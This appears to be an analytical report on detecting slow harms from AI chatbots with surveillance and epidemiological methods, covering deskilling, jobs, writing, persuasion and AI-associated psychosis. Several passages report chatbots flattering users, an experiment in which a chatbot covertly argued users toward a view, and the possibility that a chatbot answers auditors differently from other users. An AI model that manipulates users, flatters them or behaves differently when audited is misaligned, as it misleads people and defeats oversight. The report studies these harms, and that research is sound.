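People who run these systems value them mainly for situational awareness, which means following the size, spread and severity of an event that officials already know about. They argue that first detection is the wrong test. *Syndromic surveillance: two decades experience of sustainable systems* (Smith, Elliot and colleagues, 2019) presents this view, drawing on almost twenty years of work in England. England has used its systems to measure the effects of heatwaves and air pollution, and to check whether a new rotavirus vaccine reduced doctor visits for stomach illness.

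The six American departments gave similar examples. All of them tracked emergency visits related to opioids and marijuana, for which they had no other timely data. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the city's system showed a rise in mental health visits, and officials offered more services in response.

Outbreak detection is also used for reassurance. During a political convention in Denver in 2008, a sensor signaled that a possible bioterrorism agent was in the air. Emergency visits had not risen, and officials avoided a large and expensive decontamination effort. England produced daily reports for the same purpose during the 2012 Olympics.

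The more sensitive a detection system is, the more strongly a lack of alarms suggests that there is no harm. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that some harm is under way, and their system has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the system raises no alarm, the chance of harm falls to about 1 percent if the system would detect a real harm 90 percent of the time, but only to about 9 percent if it would detect one 20 percent of the time. When New York's system raised no alarm, officials could be reassured that there was no citywide surge in illness, but they had almost no evidence against an outbreak at one school.

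The defense is convincing for large events, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that very few systems could detect a small number of early cases after a biological or chemical attack, and that little has been published on what these systems cannot find. They do not compare the benefits with the costs, so it is unclear whether tracking and reassurance alone would justify building a system from scratch. A general-purpose system may also be harder to achieve than they suggest. According to *Success Factors of European Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, most European systems report quickly, but using one system for several kinds of event seems harder.

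### What carries over to slow AI harms

Speed would matter much less for detecting slow harms from AI. A five-week wait for results, like New York's in 2004, makes an alarm almost useless against a norovirus wave but is a minor delay for a slow harm. Doctors would also be less likely to find the harm first, because they have no test for it comparable to a blood culture.

One common cause of detection failure would also not apply to a diffuse harm, because it would raise counts across a whole city instead of in one school. However, the citywide rises New York detected were large. In the February 2004 alarm, vomiting was 21 percent above the expected level and diarrhea 29 percent. A harm that added 1 percent a year would take about two decades to reach the smaller of these increases. Detecting it sooner would require analysts to combine evidence over many months, which these daily systems were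 not designed to do.

The most encouraging precedent is an outbreak in the Swedish town of Skellefteå, where contaminated drinking water made about 18,500 people ill. Researchers later compared health helpline calls from areas with different water supplies, using only routine call data and a map of who drank which water. According to Hyllestad and colleagues, this comparison could have revealed the outbreak about two and a half months before officials detected it, and immediate action might then have limited it to some 2,300 cases. The case estimate assumes that nobody would have fallen ill after the warning, and the researchers already knew where to look.

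The equivalent for AI would be to group people by the product they use, and preferably by its version, instead of by where they live. If calls to a crisis line rose among users of one chatbot but not its rivals, the rise would be easier to see in that group than in the total. The helpline would have to ask callers which chatbot they used. Smith and colleagues warn against this kind of request because they have found that any extra work for health care staff makes a system hard to sustain. England's service uses only what doctors and call handlers already record. A question about chatbots would therefore be more likely to last if it became part of ordinary care than if staff asked it only for surveillance.

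Analysts can also prepare for some events in AI, because companies choose when they release or retire a model. Before that date, a health department could agree with clinics and crisis lines on what to count and record several weeks of normal activity. It could then follow the same counts afterward, much as England did for the Olympics. This would help detect sudden reactions such as the grief over GPT-4o, but a quiet first month would be no evidence against dependence that grew over the next two years.

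Any surveillance system for AI harms should also keep the records that most of these evaluations lacked. Staff would log every alarm and what they did about it, as in England, and compare the log with a list of harms discovered in other ways, as in New York. Few slow AI harms would appear on that list, but managers could partly make up for this by adding small artificial rises to a copy of the live data without telling the analysts which series they had changed. This would test whether the software flags a slow rise and whether people notice and pursue it.

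## Harms that no clinic records: skills, jobs and opinions

Clinics and helplines can record the people who contact them, but some harms can't be traced to particular people. Suppose a doctor who used to find growths in the bowels of 28 out of every 100 patients now finds them in only 22. Of every 100 patients, six now go home with a growth that the doctor would once have caught, and nobody can tell who they are.

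Analysts can still estimate an excess, the gap between the average they observe and the one they would expect if nothing had changed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers compared all deaths with the number expected from earlier years, so they did not have to decide what had killed each person. An excess needs no case definition for individuals, but any error in the expected value goes straight into the result. Four studies show different ways of getting that value:

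| Subject | What the researchers measured | Source of the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | How often doctors find growths without AI | The same clinics before AI arrived |
| Jobs | Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI | Workers of the same age in less exposed occupations |
| Writing | How often certain words appear in biomedical papers | The trend before ChatGPT |
| Opinions | Support for a universal basic income | People randomly assigned to an unmodified chatbot |

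### Skills: colonoscopy with and without AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

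The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. That difference averages about two patients per doctor over three months, too few for any of the 19 doctors in the study to notice.

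The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI. A different mix of patients, the season or a trend already under way could have caused the drop. The drop remained after statistical adjustment, but researchers can adjust only for differences that the clinics recorded.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters, which is quicker than waiting for a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

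| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither the inexperienced nor the experienced group was clearly better or worse afterward than before. Of the six experienced doctors, three found fewer growths in the last phase than in the first and three found more.

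The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. Its planners wanted to detect a change from 30 to 35 percent, which by the standard formula takes about 1,370 examinations in each phase. The trial had that many only with both groups combined. For the experienced doctors alone, the confidence interval is consistent with a lasting drop of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. For the inexperienced doctors, the first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of these doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

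The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone, but most clinics that buy such software will keep it, so the Polish situation is more common. They also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unassisted detection over three years of AI use.

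A doctor's loss of unassisted skill matters when the software fails or the doctor moves to a clinic that doesn't have it, but it doesn't necessarily harm patients while the software works.

### Jobs: young workers on the payroll

Young workers can serve as a sentinel group for the labor market. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks them using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed with ADP throughout the study period. The researchers sort occupations into five ranked groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

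Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. In the other three, it grew by about 10 percent. The excess is the difference between where employment stands and where it would be if it had kept pace:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, or 19 percent below the expected level

More experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. They are a useful check because a slump across a whole occupation should have affected them too.

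The average for all workers would have hidden this, because people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workforce studied. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap is also hard to notice because it comes from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Someone who loses a job to AI may suspect the cause, but an applicant who never gets an interview has no event to report and usually doesn't know why.

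Much of the criticism concerns what happened before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as the pandemic shut down work that people could not do from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the end of the pandemic boom, which leaves 17 to explain. The relative decline had already begun when ChatGPT appeared, and analysts who measured from mid-2020 would have blamed AI for all 30 points.

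Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. In a second version of the sample, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. Payroll records can't show whether the adjusted figures are better. They are if graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured.

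Other explanations weaken the finding less. The 18 points barely change after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and excluding technology firms makes little difference.

Several studies found no break in the labor market, including Gimbel and colleagues (2025), Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) and Chandar (2025). Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite them as showing no widespread decline in AI-exposed jobs as a whole. These studies do not refute the finding about young workers, because employment can fall sharply in a small group while the total stays flat. A more direct challenge is that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. The main sample also leaves out new companies, where some young people may have gone to work. But Tucker (2026) found a similar pattern by age and industry in government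 records.

The best evidence that the gap isn't due to chance is that it widened after the researchers announced it. As with cancer clusters, a search through enough groups will find one in decline by chance, but the researchers singled out this age group in August 2025, when the data ran to July and the shortfall was 15 percent by the present measure. After eleven more months of data, it was 19 percent. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, though the new data can't show that AI is the cause.

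### Writing: excess words

Chatbots overuse certain words. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used this to estimate how many scientists write with chatbots. They borrowed the method from studies of excess deaths. For each word, they took the share of biomedical abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, extended that trend to 2024, and subtracted the result from the actual 2024 share. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and "potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If chatbots account for the whole excess of "potential", they helped with at least 4.5 percent of abstracts.

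The researchers also ran the method on earlier years, which shows how often it raises false alarms. Between 2013 and 2019, no word rose more than one percentage point above its expected share. Several did during the pandemic, but they were words for a subject, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus", whereas nearly all the excess words of 2024 were matters of style. The published version of the study, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), concludes that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts.

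That minimum was far too low, as Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They start from the fact that the observed share of papers containing a word is a mixture. If *b* is the share of papers written with AI, then:

observed = (1 − *b*) × share in human papers + *b* × share in AI-assisted papers

Nobody knows the last share, but it can't exceed 1. Putting in 1 and solving for *b* gives a minimum:

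*b* ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33 percent expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. The excess of 17 points is a minimum estimate of the share of abstracts that were AI-assisted. A better minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 percent, because a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and so add nothing to the excess.

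The researchers then counted papers that contain at least one word from a long list of such markers. Almost every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one, so the unknown share is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true value. By this method, 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers in December 2025 had some AI-assisted text, compared with 19 percent of full papers in all of 2023.

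Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. The simulation assumed that the frequency of each word in human writing was already known, so it tested the arithmetic but not the baseline. The baseline is the method's weak point, because it extrapolates a straight line from the years before 2023 and has to extrapolate further each year. People who read a lot of AI-written text may pick up its vocabulary, which would make the estimate too high, while others now avoid words like "delves", which would make it too low. Newer models may also overuse different words. Nobody can collect a fresh baseline, because there is no longer a large body of recent papers known to be free of AI.

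More importantly, excess words measure exposure, not harm. A figure of 89 percent doesn't show that any paper is worse than it would have been without a chatbot. In 2025 the estimate was 37 percent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent for papers from elsewhere. Many authors in the second group were probably using a chatbot to correct their English, which helps them and their readers.

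To find harm, analysts would need a second count, such as the number of references to papers that do not exist. Holzwarth and colleagues cite an audit of invented references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. Excess words could provide the denominator for such a count.

### Opinions: covert persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. A slow harm could instead arise if a company quietly instructed its chatbot to favor one side of an issue and millions of users drifted toward that side without noticing.

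Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried this in an experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

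| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The 1-point estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7, and the effect is statistically significant only on the more precise scale in the first column, which combines three questions.

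The main reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the users in the covert group had seen a mention. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the covert group still never encountered the subject. Dividing the effect by the share of people reached only doubles it, to 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing mention seems to be much less persuasive than an argument.

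There was also little sign that the effect built up. Seven surveys during the eight weeks detected no shift and no upward trend. The effect was larger among people who had a conversation suited to the subject within a day of the final survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had one within a week (0.059). The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the groups may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the effect of each mention wears off quickly.

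Eight weeks is short, however, and the participants knew they were in a study. The model's instructions were also restrained, and a company might make a model more persuasive by training it to persuade than by only changing its instructions.

### Looking for one point in the polls

Suppose a chatbot company did move its users' opinions by one point. A pollster who compared two surveys, one before and one after, would need this many people in each:

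*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares in favor before and after. As in the calculation for psychosis, the first two numbers set the false-alarm risk (here 5 percent, counting both directions) and the chance of detection (80 percent). For a shift from 50 to 51 percent:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2499) / 0.0001 ≈ 39,200

| Shift from 50 percent | People needed in each poll |
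|---|---:|
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 3 points | 4,300 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 21 points | 80 |

Two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect a shift in opinion of about 6 points. If a third of the public used the chatbot, a one-point shift among its users would move the whole population by a third of a point, and each poll would need about 350,000 people to detect it. These figures assume perfect random samples. In practice, a small change in who agrees to answer can move a poll by a point, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. Opinions also shift for ordinary reasons, such as an election campaign.

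Another reason a poll would miss the experiment's effect is that the chatbot argued against each user's existing view. Supporters and opponents therefore moved in opposite directions, and their shifts would have largely canceled out in an average. A company with a political aim would presumably push everyone the same way.

Asking the same people twice requires far fewer respondents, because most of the variation in a poll comes from lasting differences between people. If answers had a correlation of 0.8 from one survey to the next (an invented figure), a pollster would need about 7,800 people instead of two samples of 39,200. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier answers, and their estimate had a standard error of 0.018. A simple comparison of the groups, with 2,566 people in the final survey, would typically have been off by about 0.04 standard deviations by chance, more than the effect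 itself.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. That is fair evidence against very large shifts in opinion, but ordinary polls could have missed a shift of one or two percentage points.

Testing the chatbot is far easier than testing the public. Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors give it the same prompts repeatedly and look for changes. If 3.4 percent of ordinary conversations mentioned a basic income, a sample of 100 would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one mention. Auditors would then compare the number and slant of the mentions with those from an earlier version of the chatbot. They could find more mentions by choosing prompts about jobs and money. However, a chatbot that tailors its answers to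 what it remembers about a user might respond differently to an auditor.

Users' impressions may also help. Participants in the covert group rated their chatbot as more biased and more eager to persuade than the control group did, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Only a large, regular survey of users would detect a difference that small.

### What could run now

Of the four, only the payroll study already supports routine monitoring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the employment figures monthly by age and exposure to AI. The data come from about 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million of the workers studied in November 2022. The dashboard has a sentinel group, a comparison group and little delay, but no alarm rule. The lab warns that the figures show a correlation in a sample that doesn't represent the whole labor market.

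The dashboard will also lose its original baseline. It includes only firms with five years of records, and the lab moves this five-year window forward every month, so by the end of 2027 the window will no longer reach back to November 2022. To keep the original comparison, the lab would have to maintain a second series with a fixed starting date, although firms would gradually drop out of it.

Researchers could also easily count excess words every month, since the papers are public and the calculation is simple. The counts would track the spread of AI in scientific writing for perhaps a few more years, until the baseline is too old to trust.

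Monitoring doctors' skills is feasible where a registry exists. Norway's national registry records whether a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters, along with the patient's age, sex and reason for the examination. It would also have to record whether AI was switched on, and clinics would have to keep doing some examinations without it. To detect a drop from 28 to 25 percent in the share of examinations that find such a growth, analysts would need about 3,400 unassisted examinations before and another 3,400 after, too many for most single clinics but not for a country. Having only experienced doctors work without the software would probably do patients little harm, because it made no measurable difference to those doctors in the Norwegian trial. Few other occupations have a comparable record. Hardly any employer regularly measures how well its programmers or writers work without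 AI, and a baseline for them would have to come from people who do not yet rely on it.

Opinion polls are the least suitable of the four. Regular audits of what chatbots write could begin now, but they would measure attempts at persuasion, not how many people changed their minds.

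## From an alarm to a cause

When clinic visits or payroll figures depart from their baseline, investigators still have to find out why. They usually work through four steps:

1. **Verify the data.** Investigators look for duplicate records, a newly added clinic, a late batch of reports or a change in how staff record a complaint.
2. **Confirm the cases.** Someone reads each record against the case definition. For *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, pairs of clinicians read 185 accounts and agreed in 71 percent of them on whether the person had delusions, a kappa of 0.52. On whether this was the person's first bout of a new mental illness, kappa was only 0.35.
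3. **Compare exposed and unexposed people.** If the exposure is harmful, it should be more common among people who fell ill than among similar people who did not.
4. **Test timing and dose.** The exposure has to come before the illness. Heavier exposure should usually bring more illness, and stopping it should often help.

Slow AI harms cause difficulties at every step.

### When the paperwork changes

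A change in coding rules can look like an epidemic. *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?* (Corredor-Waldron and Currie, 2023) examined hospital visits by 10- to 18-year-olds in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019. Suicide-related visits rose by half, from 50.3 per 10,000 teenagers in 2014–15 to 75.6 in 2018–19. Visits in which staff had recorded suicidal thoughts accounted for nearly all of that increase (24.9 of 25.3). Self-harm and suicide attempts hardly changed, and suicides in the state showed no clear trend.

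US hospitals switched to a new set of diagnostic codes in October 2015. At first, the instructions barred staff from listing suicidal thoughts if the main diagnosis was a mental illness such as depression. From October 2016, staff had to list both. Hospitals had a reason to comply quickly, because insurers often pay more for patients with several diagnoses. Recorded suicidal thoughts did not rise among the few teenagers without insurance, for whom hospitals had no such incentive.

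An earlier, smaller rise followed new advice in 2011 to screen girls, but not boys, for depression every year. Girls' recorded suicidal thoughts rose by an average of 25 percent relative to boys' in 2012–16. This is weaker evidence that the rise was an artifact, because the same gap would appear if girls' mental health had really worsened.

Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us About Child Mental Health?*, found a similar pattern across the country among 10- to 19-year-olds:

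| Measure | Increase, 2006 to 2021 |
|---|---:|
| Emergency visits with suicidal thoughts | 459% |
| Emergency visits for self-harm | 71% |
| Suicides | 66% |

Even the self-harm figure may be too high, because the new codes required staff to decide whether an injury was deliberate, a question they could previously leave open. Choi and colleagues conclude that young people's mental health worsened, but that the true rise in mental disorders was less than 30 to 50 percent. Critics of social media had cited the emergency figures as evidence of its effects, including in testimony to the US Senate in 2022.

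The same could easily happen with chatbots if clinicians start routinely asking patients about them, as articles such as Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* urge. Investigators can borrow two checks from the suicide research. They can compare an outcome that depends heavily on what staff write down with one that doesn't, such as deaths. They can also compare clinics that adopted the question with clinics that did not.

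### Who turns to a chatbot

If the records are sound and heavy chatbot users do develop psychosis more often, the link has three possible explanations, according to the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy use may be a symptom, just as taking a lot of showers is a sign that one of Sarma's patients is becoming manic. It may cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make psychosis start sooner or be more severe in someone already prone to it.

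The first explanation can produce a large false effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of adults are heavy users, but 30 percent of people in the early stages of psychosis become heavy users because they are looking for answers. At a rate of 27 new cases per 100,000 adults a year, about 8 cases would occur among the 10,000 heavy users and 19 among the other 90,000 adults. Heavy users would appear to have almost four times the risk of other adults even if chatbots were harmless. A dose test might not expose the error, because the most disturbed people might also use chatbots the most.

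A single case rarely establishes whether an AI caused the harm. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also slept little for several days, took prescribed stimulants and was inclined to magical thinking. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged her, but they can't show whether she would still have formed the belief if she had slept enough.

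Measuring use a year or more before the diagnosis would reduce the self-selection, though early symptoms can begin before that. Chatbot use and illness may also each contribute to the other. *Technological folie à deux* proposes a feedback loop in which a vulnerable person's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen the beliefs and deepen the person's isolation. If so, the question of which came first has no simple answer, and investigators would have to estimate how much using the chatbot less, or using a less agreeable one, would reduce illness.

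### Effects on people who don't use chatbots

Comparing users with non-users assumes that one person's use has no effect on anyone else. Parikh and colleagues point out that AI breaks this assumption, known as no interference, because one person's activity can change what an algorithm shows to others. Harm can also spread in more ordinary ways. If a teenager stops seeing friends, for example, the friends may become lonelier too.

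Suppose half the students in a school use companion chatbots, and that this raises the rate of depression from 10 to 12 percent among users and from 10 to 11 percent among their classmates. A comparison within the school would find a difference of 1 point, half the true effect on users, and would miss the effect on classmates. Such comparisons can also exaggerate a benefit. If job applicants who use AI take interviews from those who don't, comparing the two groups overstates AI's benefit to applicants as a whole.

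One remedy is to compare whole schools or towns with different levels of AI use. This comparison captures the effects on non-users, but it requires many schools, and schools differ in other ways. It also fails for influences that reach every school at once, such as a change to a national news feed.

### Releases, withdrawals and age limits

A chatbot's behavior can change a lot between versions that share a name. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of two versions of GPT-5 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version gave fewer acceptable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more consistent. A study that recorded only "uses GPT-5" would average the effects of the two versions.

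Investigators can also use such changes. When a company releases or withdraws a model, the exposure of millions of people changes on a known date, for reasons mostly unrelated to any one user's health. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, applied the idea to 137,154 Reddit posts from December 2022 to November 2025. They modeled the share of posts on each subject as a line that could change slope only at one of twelve OpenAI releases:

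share at time *t* = *a* + sum over releases of *g* × max(0, *t* − release date)

Each release has its own *g*, the change in slope on that date. The researchers refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a change only if it appeared in at least half of them. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about emotional attachment to it both turned upward at the release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024.

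The paper makes no formal causal claim, and its method could not support one. With twelve releases in three years, almost any upturn will fall within a couple of months of one, and the model includes no other dates. OpenAI had also begun giving ChatGPT a memory in April 2024. Posts about basic use were becoming less common, which raises every other subject's share, although that alone would not explain a sudden upturn.

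The same team designed an alarm that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a set limit however long it runs. On the old data, it detected the growth in emotional posts by October 2024, about six months before an especially flattering update drew public attention to the problem. Investigators would have had a date and a suspected cause, but no evidence yet that anyone was worse off.

A withdrawal can provide a stronger test because it may come with a comparison group. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests of August 2025, it did so only for paying users, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. They kept access until the model's retirement in February 2026, a date that *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also gives. For about six months, then, free users were without GPT-4o while paying users could still choose it. An analyst could compare the change in each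 group:

effect of losing GPT-4o = (after − before, free users) − (after − before, paying users)

Suppose, with invented figures, that new mental health crises fell from 50 to 40 a month per million free users and from 50 to 48 per million paying users. The estimate would be −10 − (−2) = −8, or eight fewer crises a month per million. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the season or news coverage. Grief over the lost model could still raise crises among free users for a few weeks and hide a longer-term benefit. No published study appears to have made this comparison, which would need health data linked to accounts.

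Age limits offer another comparison, between teenagers just below the limit and those just above it, but weak enforcement makes the difference in use between them smaller. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that users of Character.AI could easily sign up with a false age. If a limit at 18 cut use among 17-year-olds only from 30 to 20 percent, and quitting lowered a teenager's risk of depression by 2 percentage points, depression among all 17-year-olds would fall by 0.2 points. If the rate started at 10 percent, detecting a fall to 9.8 percent would take about 350,000 teenagers of each age, by the same formula as for opinion polls. Turning 18 also changes other things that could affect depression, such as whether someone is still at school.

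### What 24 of 28 cases can show

At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis came to the medical center after GPT-4o's release. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers noted that this coincided with the model's documented tendency to flatter users. The release was about 17 months into the 40-month study period, so more than half of the cases should have come afterward even if the risk had not changed.

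ChatGPT's growth matters more. If it had 100 million weekly users by early 2023, 140 million in January 2024, 850 million in December 2025 and 900 million from early 2026, with smooth growth in between, adding up the users month by month gives about 2 billion user-months before the release and 12 billion after it.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Months in the study | 17 | 23 |
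| Expected cases if they arrived evenly | 12 | 16 |
| Expected cases if they followed the number of users | 4 | 24 |
| Actual cases | 4 | 24 |

The number of recorded cases per month rose by a factor of about 4.5 after the release, and chance is a poor explanation for the rise. If the monthly rate had been constant, 24 or more cases would have come after the release in only about one in 800 such studies. But growth in the number of users is enough to explain the whole rise.

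This does not rule out harm from GPT-4o, because with only four earlier cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk per user after the release runs from about a third to four times the earlier risk. The user figures are also worldwide, and use in Tennessee may have grown differently. If GPT-4o's manner attracted users or kept them talking for longer, part of the growth in use was an effect of the model. Greater awareness among clinicians, on the other hand, would make the risk after the release look higher than it was. If clinicians had become twice as likely to note chatbot use, the same 24 cases would imply that the risk per user had fallen by about half.

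Vanderbilt's 17 patients with neutral chatbot use could help separate these explanations, because more use and better note-taking should have increased that group too. If 15 of the 17 had also come after May 2024, the timing of the psychosis cases would not be evidence against GPT-4o in particular. If only 9 had, the suspicion of GPT-4o would be stronger, though the numbers are small. It would also help to know which product each patient used. According to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the search term "ChatGPT" matched only 15 of the 28 psychosis cases.

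The accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* also cluster in time. In most of the 86 with a known date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released its especially flattering update and also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. We can't separate the effects of these changes using dates alone. The survey also opened in August 2025, and people are more likely to report recent events, so a cluster around then would be likely even if the risk had not changed.

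### Following teenagers for a year

A cohort study avoids several of these problems by recording use before anyone falls ill. Parikh and colleagues outline one on whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents:

| Part of the study | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Participants | People aged 13 to 17 who have never had a diagnosis of depression |
| Exposure | Chatbot use over 12 months, from questionnaires and phone logs |
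| Outcome | A new depressive episode, meaning a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a questionnaire for adolescents |
| Other influences to measure | Earlier mental health, family income and status, social media use and friendships |

Unlike a search of medical records, the study would include teenagers who never see a doctor and teenagers who never use a chatbot. It could also show whether risk rises steadily with use or is higher only among the heaviest users.

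Use and mood would keep affecting each other during the year. Suppose heavy use in spring lowers a teenager's mood by summer, and the low mood leads to heavier use in autumn. If analysts adjust for summer mood, they remove part of the harm done in spring from their estimate. If they don't, they blame the autumn use for a decline that came first. Standard methods for exposures that vary over time handle this by weighting. They give less weight to teenagers whose heavy use was predictable from earlier low mood, and more to those whose heavy use was unexpected. In the weighted group, past mood no longer predicts use. Weighting corrects only for influences that the researchers measured, so a family breakup that nobody asked about could still distort the result.

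The study would have to be large. Suppose one in ten participants is a heavy user, and 12 percent of heavy users become depressed within the year, compared with 10 percent of the others. The study would need about 23,000 teenagers to detect that difference. If only 11 percent of heavy users became depressed, it would need about 85,000, before allowing for those who drop out.

Parikh and colleagues list further obstacles. Time with a chatbot replaces time spent on something else, and the effect may depend on whether it replaces sleep or social media. The chatbot will also change during the study and might be gone before the results are out, though the results would still bear on later chatbots that people use in similar ways.

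A randomized experiment would give the clearest answer about cause. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, and that patients who agree donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. Volunteers from this group could then take part in supervised experiments with different chatbot settings, such as more or less flattery. Researchers would measure early effects, such as how certain people feel, whether they still consider contrary evidence, how strongly they want to continue and how they sleep that night. These experiments could show whether flattery makes people more certain of their beliefs within hours, but it would be unethical to continue them until someone became psychotic.

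### Acting before the cause is certain

A good cohort study might take three or four years, and if the harm is real, people will keep falling ill in the meantime. The published evidence is unlikely to settle the question sooner. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, only seven of which focused on AI psychosis.

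A simple rule shows how much certainty an early measure needs. If the measure would prevent harm *H* during the wait, should the danger be real, and costs *C* whether or not it is, then acting is worthwhile when:

probability that the harm is real > *C* / *H*

Suppose waiting would allow 100 units of harm. A measure with a downside of 2 units, such as making a chatbot somewhat less flattering, is worth taking if the probability of the harm exceeds 2 percent. Withdrawing the product, with a downside of 60 units, would require a probability above 60 percent. If a measure prevents only half of the harm, its threshold doubles, and withdrawal would then not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain. Nobody has reliable values for *C* and *H*, but under this rule the same weak signal can justify one response and not another.

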